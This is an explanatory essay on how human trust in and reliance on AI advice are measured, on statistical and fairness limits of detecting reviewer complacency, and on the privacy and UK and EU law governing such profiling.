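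People's confidence in themselves is also related to how much they rely on AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compared the text of AI advice with the answers people submitted after asking for it. Answers were slightly closer to the advice when people had more confidence in the AI, and slightly further from it when they had more confidence in themselves. Patton's experiments also linked automation use to the gap between trust and self-confidence. Two clerks who both rate the AI at 7 out of 10 may therefore use it differently if one rates herself at 9 and the other at 4.

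Momentary trust ratings can indicate how readily people will accept an AI's advice. In the language-model experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, people who received no adaptive help switched to the AI's wrong answers more than half the time when their trust was high, but followed its right answers only about 35% of the time when their trust was below 5 out of 10.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with behaviour across four experiments. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and could then change their answers. In the last experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. A language model that had been right every time persuaded people on 90% of final questions, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. Participants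 also rated the first model as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7). With human advisers, a good record made no significant difference to persuasion or rated reliability.

Ratings and behaviour therefore agreed at the level of groups. They disagreed in an earlier experiment when participants got no feedback. Participants' ratings of how deceptive a model was depended on whether it had been helpful, but how often it persuaded them did not differ significantly. On the final question, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. Most office reviewers get little feedback, so the result without feedback is probably the better guide to their work.

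*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a new questionnaire designed for language models, with two parts, "closeness" and "reliance". People's answers fitted that structure very well. This shows that the statements group together as intended, but not that people with high "reliance" scores follow a model's advice more often.

### What a low correlation can mean

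The simplest explanation is that trust and reliance are different things with partly different causes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains how a hard task can push them in opposite directions. The automation makes more visible mistakes, so people trust it less, but they also find the task harder themselves and may rely on the automation more.

Another explanation is noise. Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is, according to the attenuation formula:

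observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If trust and switching truly correlate at 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the trust questionnaire and 0.5 for the switch fraction, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.4, or 0.32. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a switch fraction. For example, if people's true switching probabilities average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each person has only ten disagreements with the AI, the reliability is about 0.51.

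But noise of that size can't explain all of Patton's result. Correcting the correlation of 0.15 with the same reliabilities raises it to 0.24, which is still low. A true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.15 only if the behavioural measure had a reliability of about 0.11, which would make it nearly useless.

A narrow range of trust scores also weakens their correlation with behaviour. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that Jian and colleagues' questionnaire skews answers toward positive ratings. If almost everyone scores 5 or 6 out of 7, there is little variation to relate to behaviour. Halving the spread of trust scores would typically reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28, even without measurement error.

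The survey question may also be too general to match the specific action recorded in the log. Holland and colleagues used the statement "I can trust the automated detection system," whereas the log recorded whether a person switched on particular images. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that trust affects dependence only when people have a clear choice and depending on the automation carries some risk. A clerk who can't reject a recommendation without a supervisor's signature has little choice, so her trust may hardly show in the log. Trust and reliance match much better when people rate both for the same few minutes. Supervisors of the simulated grocery robot rated how much they had trusted it and relied on it, and *When To Seek Help* (2024) reports that the two ratings rose together in nearly a straight line. Some of that agreement may come from people wanting to sound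 consistent.

Different trust questionnaires can also give different results. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that two established trust scales measure different things. An estimate that correlates weakly with one scale may therefore correlate more strongly with the other.

### Between people and within one person

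All of Patton's correlations compare different people. Someone who wants to know whether a reviewer has stopped checking needs to follow one person over time, and the two relationships can even have opposite signs. Consider three reviewers who rate their trust from 0 to 10 in the morning and the afternoon:

| Reviewer | Trust, morning | Letters checked, morning | Trust, afternoon | Letters checked, afternoon |
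| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 30% | 6 | 10% |
| B | 6 | 60% | 8 | 40% |
| C | 8 | 90% | 10 | 70% |

Each reviewer checks less when her trust in the AI is higher. But the reviewers who trust the AI most on average also check the most, perhaps because their checks have shown them that it is usually right. An analyst who had only each person's average would wrongly conclude that a reviewer checks more when her trust rises.

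Ebinger and colleagues' simulator study offers some evidence on how trust and behaviour change within the same people. Its 40 drivers could watch videos while the car drove itself, first in good conditions and then in heavy rain, with slight swerves and a threatened loss of pay. From the first drive to the second, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. The average number of times drivers took control rose from 1.32 to 3.32, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%. Trust and behaviour changed together far more clearly than one would expect from Patton's average.

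However, the rain and swerves could have affected trust and monitoring separately. A driver may watch the road in a storm because storms are dangerous, however much she trusts the car. To show that trust itself is related to monitoring, researchers would need to compare changes in each driver's trust with changes in her monitoring while conditions stayed the same.

### Whether trust can validate an estimate of complacency

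One advantage of testing a trace-based estimate against a questionnaire is that the answers don't come from the log. Trust is also one reason people check less. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described the connection: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust ratings can also point to a remedy. A reviewer who checks little because she thinks the AI never errs needs to see some of its errors, while one who distrusts it but has no time needs fewer letters to review.

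The objections are more serious. A trust rating shows neither how much a person checks nor how much she needs to. Nor can trust stand in for checking when the two are only loosely related. Suppose an estimate correlates 0.5 with trust, which many researchers would consider a success, and trust correlates −0.31 with monitoring. If *a* and *b* are these two correlations, the estimate's own correlation with monitoring can lie anywhere in the range

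*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

which here runs from −0.98 to 0.67. The estimate could be an excellent measure of monitoring, a useless one, or one that points the wrong way. Even an estimate that correlated 0.9 with trust could have a correlation with monitoring anywhere from −0.69 to 0.14.

An estimate of complacency can be correct even if it doesn't match how much people say they trust the AI. An overworked clerk may distrust the AI and still approve its letters unread, and a good detector should flag her. The monitoring scale from Merritt and colleagues measures something closer to complacency than trust is, but an employee who knows that her employer will read her answers has an obvious reason to say that she checks carefully.

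Trust ratings can validate narrower claims. If a model's hidden state is called "trust", it should rise and fall with the trust people report, which momentary ratings can test. Average ratings can test whether a new version of the AI changed a group's opinion of it. For complacency, the better criterion is whether people catch planted errors or open the files that a check requires. A company could collect trust ratings alongside those results and compare reviewers who gave the same rating. If the complacency estimate still predicted which of them would miss an error, it would contain information about checking that the ratings lack.

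## Differences between people and how much data one person needs

To predict which reviewer will miss an error, a model has to fit individuals as well as the department as a whole. Suppose two thirds of a department's reviewers accept 20% of the AI's errors and the other third accept 80%. A model that predicts 40% for everyone will match the department's average, but it will be 20 percentage points too high for most reviewers and 40 points too low for the rest.

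Estimating each person's rate from her own record is difficult because a good AI system makes few errors, which leaves few chances to see how she responds to one.

### Three errors in a hundred decisions

An AI system that errs 3% of the time makes about three errors in 100 decisions. Suppose a reviewer accepts all three. The usual 95% interval for her true acceptance rate for errors runs from 29% to 100%, so she may catch most errors or none of them. The lower limit is 29% because someone who accepts each error with probability 0.29 has about a 2.5% chance (0.29³) of accepting three in a row.

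To estimate a rate within a margin *m*, an analyst needs roughly this many errors:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

If the rate is near 50%, a margin of ten percentage points requires 96 errors, or 3,200 decisions with this AI. A reviewer who handles 50 letters a day would need 64 working days. If her rate is near 10% or 90%, about 35 errors are enough, but that still takes more than 1,100 decisions. Airport researchers recommended a similar number, about 100 projected threats per screener.

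The formula also assumes that her rate stays constant and that the errors are equally hard to spot. Her overall acceptance rate can be estimated much more precisely, since 97 acceptances in 100 decisions give an interval of about 91% to 99%. But that rate contains little information about checking.

### Three ways to use a short record

A personal baseline compares a reviewer with her own past. The analyst records her acceptance rate and reading times for a period, such as a month, and then looks for changes. This is fair to someone who has always worked quickly, but it misses a reviewer who has never checked anything, because her behavior doesn't change.

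A hierarchical model estimates the group and its members together. It draws each person's estimate toward the group average, and does so more strongly when her record is short. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of errors on average and most of them are within about 15 points of that. With that spread, the average carries as much weight as ten observed errors, so the model treats a new reviewer as if she had already seen ten errors and accepted four:

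estimate = (4 + errors accepted)/(10 + errors seen)

A reviewer who accepts three out of three errors gets an estimated acceptance rate of 7/13, or 54%, with an interval of 28% to 79%. *A race to belief* (2025), a study of how students choose between AI and human informants, uses a hierarchical model instead of fitting each student separately, partly for this kind of added precision. The drawback is that estimates for unusual people stay close to the average until those people have long records. The company most wants to find reviewers who accept every error, but after three errors such a reviewer's estimate is only 14 points above average.

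A mixture model assumes that people come in a few types. In the department with two types, the first accepts 20% of errors and the second accepts 80%. The chance of accepting all three errors is 0.008 for the first type and 0.512 for the second. Since a third of reviewers belong to the second type, the probability that this reviewer does is 97% by Bayes' rule, and her estimated acceptance rate is 78%.

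| Errors accepted | Own record only | Hierarchical (most people near 40%) | Mixture (20% and 80% types) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 31% | 20% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 78% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because they describe different departments. The analyst's assumption about the group changes the same reviewer's estimate by 24 points after three errors, but by almost nothing after 30. The mixture also can't give an estimate above 80%, however long the record, even for a reviewer who truly accepts 95% of errors.

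### Types of decision-maker in three datasets

*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) models people's use of AI recommendations as a mixture of several types of person. A person first forms her own judgement from the facts of the case. She then averages her confidence in the AI's answer with the confidence the AI reports. If she gives the answer a 40% chance of being right and the AI reports 80%, the result is 60%. Finally, she compares the expected value of accepting the answer with that of rejecting it. The types differ in how they judge cases, how large a penalty they perceive for a mistake, and how sensitive they are to differences in value.

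The researchers fitted the model to existing data on three tasks in which laypeople predicted loan defaults, diabetes or income. They tried two to six types and chose the number using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They then compared the model with six other methods on a randomly chosen fifth of the data.

The table converts their main score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the decision a person actually made.

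| Task | Types | Typical probability, *Mix and Match* | Typical probability, best rival | Accuracy, *Mix and Match* | Accuracy, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 3 | 61% | 60% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 66% | 64% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Income | 2 | 52% | 49% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

The gains are real but small, and on accuracy the model won only one task of three. On income, a method that gave every decision a 50% chance would have beaten all the rivals on the probability score and come close to *Mix and Match*. (The score punishes confident mistakes heavily, so a model can do badly on it and still be right 80% of the time.)

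It isn't clear that the types produced the gains. The researchers never tried a version with one type, and the rival methods differed from theirs in other ways too.

A more basic problem for judging an employee is that the model doesn't use the person's own record. It assigns types to decisions, and for a new decision it infers the mix of types from similar cases in the training data. Two clerks who receive the same claim and the same recommendation would therefore get the same prediction, even if one always checks and the other never does. Lu and colleagues present assigning types to decisions as a strength, because one person may decide differently in different situations. That may well be true, but the resulting model describes how a population responds to cases.

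The model estimated what people would have decided alone, using only decisions they made with AI. Its estimates were about as accurate as those of a model trained on unaided decisions, and more accurate when unaided decisions were scarce. A company might therefore not need to turn the AI off to learn how its reviewers would decide alone, at least for simple yes-or-no decisions like these.

### Sorting people by how their trust changes

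Guo and Yang's formula, which raises estimated trust after each success and lowers it after each failure, fitted most of their participants. They called these people "Bayesian decision makers". The others were "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", who had almost no trust throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reports the same three types in a different task.

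Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the exercise with 130 people and a less reliable machine. Participants steered a drifting circle with a joystick while a detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time, reported whether drone photographs showed a threat. They had to press a button to switch from the steering display to the photographs, so the log recorded whether they looked. After each of 100 trials, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

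| Type | People | Followed without looking | Looked for themselves | Score out of 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 42% | 51% | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 18% | 78% | 963 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 40% | 54% | 1,087 |

Chung and Yang used only the trust ratings to form the groups, so the difference in looking is an independent finding, and one of the clearer links between trust and checking. But the disbelievers, who looked more, were not significantly better at finding threats, and they lost many points on steering.

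Knowing a person's type still doesn't tell you much about how often they check. Among the Bayesian decision makers, the rate of following without looking had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, more than the 24-point gap between their average and the disbelievers'. Some Bayesian decision makers must have looked nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The researchers also tried to predict each person's type from a questionnaire completed beforehand. The groups differed significantly on seven of its 28 measures, including neuroticism and the expectation that automation will be nearly perfect. A decision tree using those seven was right 70.0% of the time on people held back for testing. But 91 of the 130 participants, also 70%, were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would do about as well. The tree did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that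 guess would always miss. However, the researchers had picked the seven measures using all 130 people, including those in the test, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

### Two wrong answers in six minutes

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured each person's behaviour directly and then adapted the AI to it. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many fictional aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a best medicine and sometimes a second that worked less well. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A participant's overreliance rate was the share of inferior and wrong recommendations they adopted. The researchers called the half of participants with the higher rates "overreliers".

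In the first experiment, 147 people received deliberately wrong recommendations on the third puzzle and every fourth one after that. Two of these probes, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to put people in the correct half 92% of the time. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, presumably because even people who check can go wrong on a hard puzzle. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI and personality scores did not raise accuracy above 92%.

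An accuracy of 92% is surprisingly good for two observations. If people's rates had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two probes would have sorted only about 75% of them correctly. Perhaps the participants fell into two fairly distinct groups, or perhaps the test was too easy. The paper's introduction describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting behaviour on later puzzles, but according to its methods section, each person's rate was calculated over the first half of the session, when the probes appeared. If that rate included the probes, the prediction was partly tested on the same data it was based on.

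The result doesn't contradict the figure of 96 errors, because sorting people into halves is much easier than estimating a rate. The overrelier label is also relative, so half of any group will get it, even in a department where everyone checks well.

In the second experiment, with 526 people, the software classified each person after two probes and chose what to show. Overreliers saw the AI's recommendation when the AI was certain and nothing when it was uncertain. Everyone else usually saw the recommendation straight away. Comparison groups got the policy meant for the other type, a random policy, or the recommendation straight away every time.

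Overreliers did better with the policy meant for them. Their accuracy was 3 points above the AI's with that policy, but 3 points below it when they always saw the recommendation first. For the other participants, no policy was significantly better. Across the whole group, accuracy was 4 points above the AI's with both the adapted policy and the always-first policy.

The improvement for overreliers would probably be smaller with realistic estimates of uncertainty. The simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the adapted policy hid every wrong recommendation from overreliers. This is unrealistic, because an insurance company whose software could identify every wrong letter wouldn't need reviewers to find them.

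### Why personality questionnaires did poorly

A questionnaire would be convenient because an employer could use it before a person had handled any cases. In the first experiment, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) and on openness. In the second, neither difference was significant. Overreliers were instead more agreeable, less neurotic and less inclined to actively open-minded thinking, which the first experiment did not measure. Because the predictors changed between experiments with the same puzzles and similar participants, a questionnaire based on them would not be much use for judging a new employee.

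Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the tendency to overrely may depend on the task, the form of the AI's help and how the person feels that day, rather than being a fixed trait. If so, the software has to learn it from behaviour each time.

Demographics don't predict reliance any more dependably. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), the chance of changing an answer to follow the AI fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age, and more open people also relied on it less. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports that reliance had zero correlation with age and no relationship with gender, education or employment sector.

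### Other days, other tasks and new versions

Within one session, overreliance seems fairly stable. In earlier experiments by Swaroop's group, people who overrelied in the first half tended to do so in the second. However, behavior in a first five-minute shift predicted who would overrely later only when that shift had timers on the screen. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, so it may have missed a real relationship, but the result is still a reason not to apply a baseline from a quiet week to a busy one.

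The software's behaviour can also change the trait it has measured. In the second experiment, people classified as not overrelying later adopted 41% of the AI's wrong recommendations under the policy adapted to them, compared with 18% under the random policy. Swaroop and colleagues think the random policy taught people to verify the AI's suggestions. The analysis was exploratory, but if they are right, a label assigned after six minutes can soon be out of date because of how the software acted on it.

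There is less evidence about longer periods. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated sessions with a chatbot, and in every condition they came to see it as more competent and felt closer to it. The study measured perceptions, so it doesn't establish that they checked less, but it gives a reason to expect that a baseline from someone's first week will drift. None of these experiments followed the same people from one kind of task to another. The mix of types Lu and colleagues found varied a lot between the loan, diabetes and income tasks, but those were separate datasets, so the people may have differed as well as the tasks.

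A new version of the AI can invalidate a reviewer's baseline. Suppose that in 1,000 letters the old version makes 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. A reviewer misses one obvious error and six subtle ones, so she accepts 7 of the 30 errors, or 23%. In the same number of letters, the new version makes only the 10 subtle errors. She reads just as carefully and again misses six, so the share of errors she accepts rises to 60%. A detector would report a sharp drop in checking, although fewer errors now reach customers.

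An update to the AI can also make a person complacent without any change in her behavior. A clerk who has learned that the AI is always right about car claims may sensibly stop checking them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls an update "locally compatible" with a user's beliefs if the new version is right in every case where she trusts the AI and the old version was right. An update that improves the AI overall but introduces errors on car claims fails this test. After such an update, the clerk checks too little, even though her log looks the same as it did the week before.

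A user may not know that the AI has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) studied people matching faces in historical photographs while the software switched between a 2017 and a 2021 recognition model without telling them. People had trouble noticing the change, though it affected their behaviour and performance. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), people working with an AI can perform substantially worse after an update, then recover as they learn how the new version behaves. The paper also argues that some users may defer to a new version simply because it is the latest, which would be a real decline in checking.

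The safest course is to start a new baseline with each version and use the old one only as a weak starting assumption. But if the company updates its AI every two months, a reviewer who handles 50 letters a day will never reach 3,200 decisions with one version.

A language model used for measurement can also change. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) tested how consistently Google's Gemini models scored the same material across repeated runs. One class of scores was very consistent with Gemini 2.0 Flash but much less so with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging four runs largely solved the problem, but is less practical for software that has to react while a person is working.

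### When errors fall unequally on groups

A detector can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The best evidence of this risk concerns language and culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 36 Indians and 29 Americans wrote short texts in English with an AI that suggested phrases. On average, the Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and the Americans accepted 19%, a significant difference.

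If both groups' rates followed a bell curve with the reported spread, a threshold that flagged 10% of the Americans' texts would flag about 17% of the Indians'. The real rates probably don't fit a bell curve exactly, but a modest difference in averages can make one group's texts much more likely to be flagged.

The paper also reports that Indian writers modified suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but this is weak evidence that they accepted more without checking less. The researchers resampled their data 100 times and ran a significance test on the resamples, which makes almost any difference look significant. The gap is smaller than its margin of error, and people who accept more suggestions have more of them to modify.

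*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) likewise found that non-native English writers accepted more suggestions than native ones. The suggestions may have helped them more, or they may have had more trouble spotting problems in them, and the acceptance rate is consistent with both explanations. The difference matters to an employer because only trouble spotting problems would leave more errors in the letters.

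Workload probably matters too. In one of the earlier alien experiments, people who saw the AI's recommendation first adopted 59% of its inferior and wrong suggestions when timers were on the screen, and 41% when they weren't. If a company gives its night shift more letters per hour, that shift will probably miss more errors and be flagged more often.

The argument about seniority is mostly conjecture. If experienced reviewers catch more errors, a model that pulls their estimates toward the average of a mostly junior team will overstate how many errors they accept. But long experience with a reliable AI could equally make people check less.

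The effects of disability on interaction traces are also conjecture, based on how analysts calculate the features. None of the studies described here measured them. Someone who listens to a draft through a screen reader may check every word without scrolling or moving the mouse, and a detector trained on mouse activity could classify that as neglect. Someone who types slowly because of a motor impairment might look careful whether or not they are.

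A company could test for such differences by planting the same errors for every group and comparing how often the detector flags people who catch them. It would need about 370 careful reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 10% and 17%. Few employers have 370 reviewers who use screen readers, so a detector could treat these reviewers unfairly for years without this showing up in the company's statistics.

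## Privacy and the law on profiling a person's reliance

A reliance profile is a stored, updated estimate of how one identifiable person relies on AI. Building one can reveal a lot about that person that has nothing to do with whether they check the AI's output. For example, a detector that mistakes a screen-reader user for someone who neglects her checks has also collected evidence that she may have a disability, which she may never have mentioned at work.

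### What a profile gives away

The simplest log holds a name, a time and the word "accept", while richer recordings capture whatever is on the screen. Padmakumar and colleagues saved a screenshot each time the developers they studied took an action. In an insurance office, such screenshots would include customers' medical letters and the reviewer's private messages.

Inference produces information about people that nobody entered. Tejeda and colleagues' model has to estimate how skilled a person is without AI before it can estimate her switching probability, so an employer who wanted only the switching probability would also get an ability score. Akash and colleagues' model estimated workload alongside trust. A model that tracks a hidden state through the day might show that a clerk checks less every afternoon from three o'clock. The cause could be fatigue, medication, a new baby or a heavier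 caseload after lunch. The model can't identify the cause, but a manager who sees the curve will probably guess at one.

A profile can also show how easily someone is persuaded. Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the AI's arguments to how much each person trusted it, and Swaroop and colleagues hid some recommendations from people who tended to overrely on the AI. Both groups wanted people to make better decisions, but a software vendor whose contract depends on a high acceptance rate could use the same estimates to show each person whatever makes them most likely to accept the AI's recommendations.

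Storing estimates of a person's complacency can make one bad afternoon look like a habit, and the stored records are worth stealing. A fraudster who learned from them which clerk approves claims unread after four o'clock would know when to submit a false one. Companies also tend to find new uses for stored profiles. A company that collected an estimate to trigger reminders may later use it to decide whom to promote or make redundant, even though most of a detector's flags can be false when complacency is uncommon.

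### A proposal for continuous scoring

*AI Autopilot Risk* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes a system that would make such estimates continuously. It is a technical disclosure, published in February 2026; people often publish these to stop others from patenting an idea. The software would monitor how fast a person responds, what she accepts, how long she spends on each output and how engaged she is over a session. It would combine these signals into an "Autopilot Risk Score" and, when the score rose, intervene to restore her attention without slowing the work much. Bhatnagar suggests it for office assistants, financial review and the centres where security analysts handle alerts.

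None of the four signals shows whether an output was wrong or worth checking, so the score would have the same weaknesses as other estimates based on acceptance and timing. For example, it would flag a reviewer who sensibly glances at routine letters. The proposal does have one privacy advantage. Because the score is meant to reflect the current state of a person's oversight, warning her doesn't require a long history or a report to her manager, though a company could still choose to keep such records.

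Employers can already get some of the data needed to profile a worker's reliance on AI from records such as Anthropic's Cowork log and GitHub's reports on code review. GitHub's "passive" label describes how someone uses the product, but a manager could easily read it as a judgment of the person.

### Stress, and overrides for show

Most research on workplace monitoring predates these products. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers reported more stress. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. In another meta-analysis, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and slightly more counterproductive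 behaviour, such as breaking rules, among monitored workers.

A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people, so the average effect is small. It may be larger for someone whose job depends on a score she can't see or dispute. These studies covered monitoring in general, and an estimate of how much a person thinks for herself may feel more intrusive than a count of her phone calls.

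People also change their behaviour to suit the measure. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity. A reviewer whose employer measures reading time can leave each file open for 30 seconds without reading it. If the employer counts overrides, she can add a few token ones.

Counting overrides can push careful people into doing this too. Suppose an AI system gets 3% of letters wrong, and a company expects each reviewer to override at least three of the 100 she handles in a week. Even a reviewer who catches every error will fall short in 42% of weeks, because the AI will have made fewer than three. To meet the target in those weeks, she has to reject a letter that was right. When the output is a decision about a claim or a job application, such an override gives the claimant or applicant the wrong answer.

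### Pressure to prove that the review is real

UK law gives organisations a strong reason to measure how much their reviewers rely on AI. Since 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), special rules have applied to significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing", meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. A significant decision, such as refusing someone a job or insurance, is one with a legal or similarly serious effect. The rules still apply if a person presses the accept button without thinking.

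The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that many employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Employers told the ICO that managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand, but they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications.

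In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The same manager's decisions in one recruitment round may therefore count as human for successful applicants but automated for unsuccessful ones.

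Self-reports make the situation look better. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Those organisations use AI for many purposes, so the two findings don't directly conflict. But many of the recruiters would presumably also have said they check.

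How much checking is enough to avoid complacency depends on how often the AI is wrong. The legal test in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is no less strict when the AI is more accurate. Every time a reviewer makes a decision about a person, the ICO expects her to understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. A manager who glances at candidates the tool marks red, because it is nearly always right about them, might be using her time sensibly, but her decisions would still be solely automated.

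The draft also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. It warns that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because they leave some decisions without human review. That warning concerns people who check only a few of the AI's decisions, so it doesn't stop a company from auditing a random sample of decisions that people have already reviewed.

Other ICO advice leads more directly to monitoring the reviewers. In 2019 the regulator wanted organisations' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI, and wanted reviewers to face no penalty for overriding it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends logging overrides with the reasons for them and giving reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", a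 practice close to planting an error, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to make sure that human input is meaningful.

A rule that requires reviewers to log their reasons for overriding the AI could backfire, because agreeing would then take less work than disagreeing. A company could balance this by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances.

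### Limits on the monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it define profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. Their examples include performance at work, health, reliability and behaviour, so a profile of someone's reliance on AI clearly qualifies. Profiling is legal, but an employer needs a lawful basis for it. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because employees can't easily refuse, so an employer is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests".

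To do that, it has to show that the processing is necessary. The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) explains that this means there is no reasonable and less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. An employer also shouldn't collect data merely because they might be useful one day, or keep them longer than it needs them. Any inference it uses AI to make about a person has to be accurate enough. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the 2025 legislation, but the principles remain law.

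Necessity seems to be the hardest legal requirement for continuous profiling to meet. A company can test whether its claims department catches errors by planting some, without keeping a file on each clerk, so it will find it hard to argue that it needs the profiles.

The employer must also tell staff what it is doing, though it doesn't have to disclose the timing of planted errors. Checking can also intrude on other people's privacy, since a claims clerk who checks properly opens more customers' medical files. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, an older guide, acknowledges that reviewers may need to see additional personal data to validate an AI's output.

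A manager who acts on a complacency flag is, like the clerk, reviewing the output of an automated system. If she issues a warning whenever the software recommends one, the warning may itself be a solely automated decision. The ICO's guidance on monitoring workers still describes the rules from before 2026, but one of its examples remains useful. After customers of a courier service complain about missing deliveries, a manager examines the vehicle's tracking data and talks to the driver about the delays before deciding on a warning, so the decision is the manager's own. In an insurance office, the manager could similarly reread letters that the clerk approved and ask the clerk how she works.

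In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that calculates complacency scores if employers nearly always follow them.

### Two ways to reduce the conflict

An organisation can document the decision instead of profiling the person who made it. For a rejected job applicant, the record might contain the facts the manager considered, the tool's recommendation and a sentence on why she agreed with it. This still includes some personal data about the manager, but not a score for her attention. The record is also closer than such a score to what a rejected applicant would want to know. However, a manager can paste the same sentence into 200 records or have an AI write it, so an auditor would need to compare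 a sample of the records with the applications.

UK organisations can also stop claiming that a person decides. The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement in each decision and automated decisions with safeguards. If they automate, they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that knows its managers only glance at candidates rated red could openly automate those rejections and have staff review the appeals instead. It would have far fewer reviews to verify, and so less reason to monitor the reviewers.

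This option has limits. UK law sets stricter conditions for full automation when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. The EU's GDPR is generally stricter than UK law, allowing fully automated significant decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. Many rejected applicants would also never appeal, so mistakes about them would go uncorrected.

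### Automation bias and emotions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that drafts acknowledgements of insurance claims generally isn't.

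The Act does not require anyone to measure automation bias in a particular employee. Users must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection rules, provide otherwise. These logs are meant for tracing risks in how the system works. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified a result.

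A complacency detector could be high-risk under the EU AI Act, which puts AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour in that category. The detector would then need its own human overseers, who would have to watch for automation bias in themselves. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. This rule could apply to an employer that turned a general analytics tool into a staff-rating system.

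The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as a ban on inferring emotions from biometric data. On that reading, the ban would cover emotions inferred from keystrokes only if keystrokes count as biometric data, which depends on which law applies.

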